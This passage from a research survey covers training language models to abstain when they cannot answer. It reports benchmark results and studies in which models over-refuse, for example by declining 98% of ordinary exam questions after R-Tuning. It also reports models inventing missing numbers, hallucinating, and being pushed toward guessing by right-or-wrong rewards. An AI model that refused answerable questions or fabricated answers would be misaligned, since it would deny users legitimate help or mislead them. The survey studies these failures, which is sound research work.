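*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains models that search for information before answering, and varies the reward for abstaining by question. Apart from some adjustments, this reward is 1 minus the share of the model's attempts at the question that are right. If 80% of its attempts succeed, abstaining earns 0.2 while answering earns 0.8 on average, but if only 10% succeed, abstaining earns 0.9. Answering therefore earns more on average whenever the model is right more than half the time. A further penalty reduces the reward for abstaining if the model starts to abstain too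 often.

According to *KARL* (2026), which proposes another reward, explicit abstention methods such as TruthRL reduce false answers but still cause over-refusal and lower overall accuracy.

### Questions that nobody could answer

A model has reason to abstain when it doesn't know a fact, but also when a question leaves out necessary information, assumes something false, or has no agreed answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 such questions. In one example, a user asks how much of a drug to give a dog and states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight.

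The main measure was recall, the share of these questions on which a model abstained. Asking for clarification or pointing out a false assumption also counted as abstaining. Another language model classified the responses, and its labels matched those of human annotators 88% of the time.

Recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a medical dataset with missing details. Increasing Llama 3.1 from 8 to 405 billion weights had almost no effect on average. Models rarely abstained on questions they should have answered, so the larger problem was too few refusals, whereas R-Tuning produced too many.

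Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they were made from, and found that the reasoning models' abstention recall was 24% lower on average. It was lower even on mathematics, where the reasoning models were more accurate on answerable problems. The researchers made school mathematics problems unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question, and the reasoning models often invented the missing numbers.

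Longer reasoning usually raised accuracy without improving abstention. Uncertainty often appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain.

Checkpoints from the training of Tülu 3, an openly documented model, help show where in training the problem arises. Supervised fine-tuning and training on human preferences improved abstention on most kinds of question, but the final stage, reinforcement learning with a reward for verifiably correct answers, reduced it. This fits the earlier argument that a right-or-wrong reward encourages guessing, though Kirichenko and colleagues offer that explanation only as a hypothesis.

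The benchmark's models, such as GPT-4o and o1, are no longer current, so its scores do not describe the best models of late 2026.

### Whether refusal carries over

Zhang and colleagues called refusal a "meta-skill" that transfers between tasks. After training on five datasets, their models also ranked answers better on a sixth. Zhang's team also tested R-Tuning on questions with false assumptions, such as why mice can catch cats, and questions about invented creatures. After R-Tuning, LLaMA-7B declined to answer 95% to 99% of these questions across three datasets, compared with 18% to 35% after ordinary fine-tuning.

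These three tests contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that declined everything would have scored 100%. Over-refusal could explain much of the result. After training on MMLU, the replacement version of the 3-billion-weight model declined 98% of ordinary exam questions on new subjects.

Later evidence is less encouraging. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) trained models to abstain on questions about facts that change over time, and found that this ability was hard to transfer to other kinds of question. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites a similar finding by Feng and colleagues (2024) for instruction tuning across subjects and models.

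Refusal can depend on the prompt's wording. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" if a question was unanswerable. When the researchers removed this instruction from all the test prompts, the model failed on every unanswerable question. They recommend putting the instruction in the system prompt, the text a developer places before each conversation. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that such a prompt increased abstention, but doubted that it improved the models' reasoning about uncertainty.

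### Abstention in recent commercial models

OpenAI has published figures that show a much better trade-off than R-Tuning's. Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, in the company's summary of their paper.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model gave 2 fewer right answers and 49 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than o4-mini. When it answered, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini. But the models differ in more than how often they abstain. The newer one may be able to answer some questions that o4-mini can't, which would offset some of the right answers it loses by abstaining unnecessarily. The figures also come from the models' developer.

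Independent tests show that a model with high accuracy can still fail to abstain on questions it cannot answer correctly. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, introduced a knowledge test that gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The company also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right.

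Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy in Artificial Analysis's results, at 57%, but a net score of only 20. It must therefore have answered about 37% of the questions wrongly and abstained on about 6%, which gives a hallucination rate of 86%. A version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest rate at the time, 17%.

In the autumn, Artificial Analysis reported a hallucination rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Some current models therefore give few wrong answers to questions of this kind, although changes to the test may partly explain the difference. The hallucination rate does not show over-refusal, since a model that declined every question would score zero. It is also weak evidence of how models handle questions with missing information.

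### How this differs from outlier exposure

Kang and colleagues' finding resembles outlier exposure in classifiers, in that the training targets for unfamiliar inputs determine how the model responds to unfamiliar test inputs. But an image classifier loses no correct answers by being unsure about auxiliary outliers, which belong to none of its known classes, whereas most of R-Tuning's unknown questions have right answers that the model might produce. For 23% of the facts in Gekhman and colleagues' data, the model's most likely answer was right with some sets of worked examples and wrong with others, so any division into known and unknown is partly arbitrary.

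Developers can reuse the same photographs as outliers for many classifiers with the same classes. The questions a language model cannot answer vary by model, so developers have to identify them for each one, and the labels recording which questions the model cannot answer can become outdated during training.

Training a model to answer "I don't know" is also closer to adding an extra class than to training it towards a uniform prediction. The model learns to give those words a high probability, so low token probabilities no longer identify the questions it cannot answer. The replacement version of R-Tuning also sets the balance between answering and declining during training, whereas the main version keeps a confidence score, so a user can still choose the threshold.

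Questions with missing information or false assumptions resemble auxiliary outliers more closely, because no model can answer them as asked and developers can reuse them. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that such questions are scarce in current training data. They suggest adding more examples with missing context during supervised fine-tuning, which made Tülu 3 worse at noticing when context was missing.
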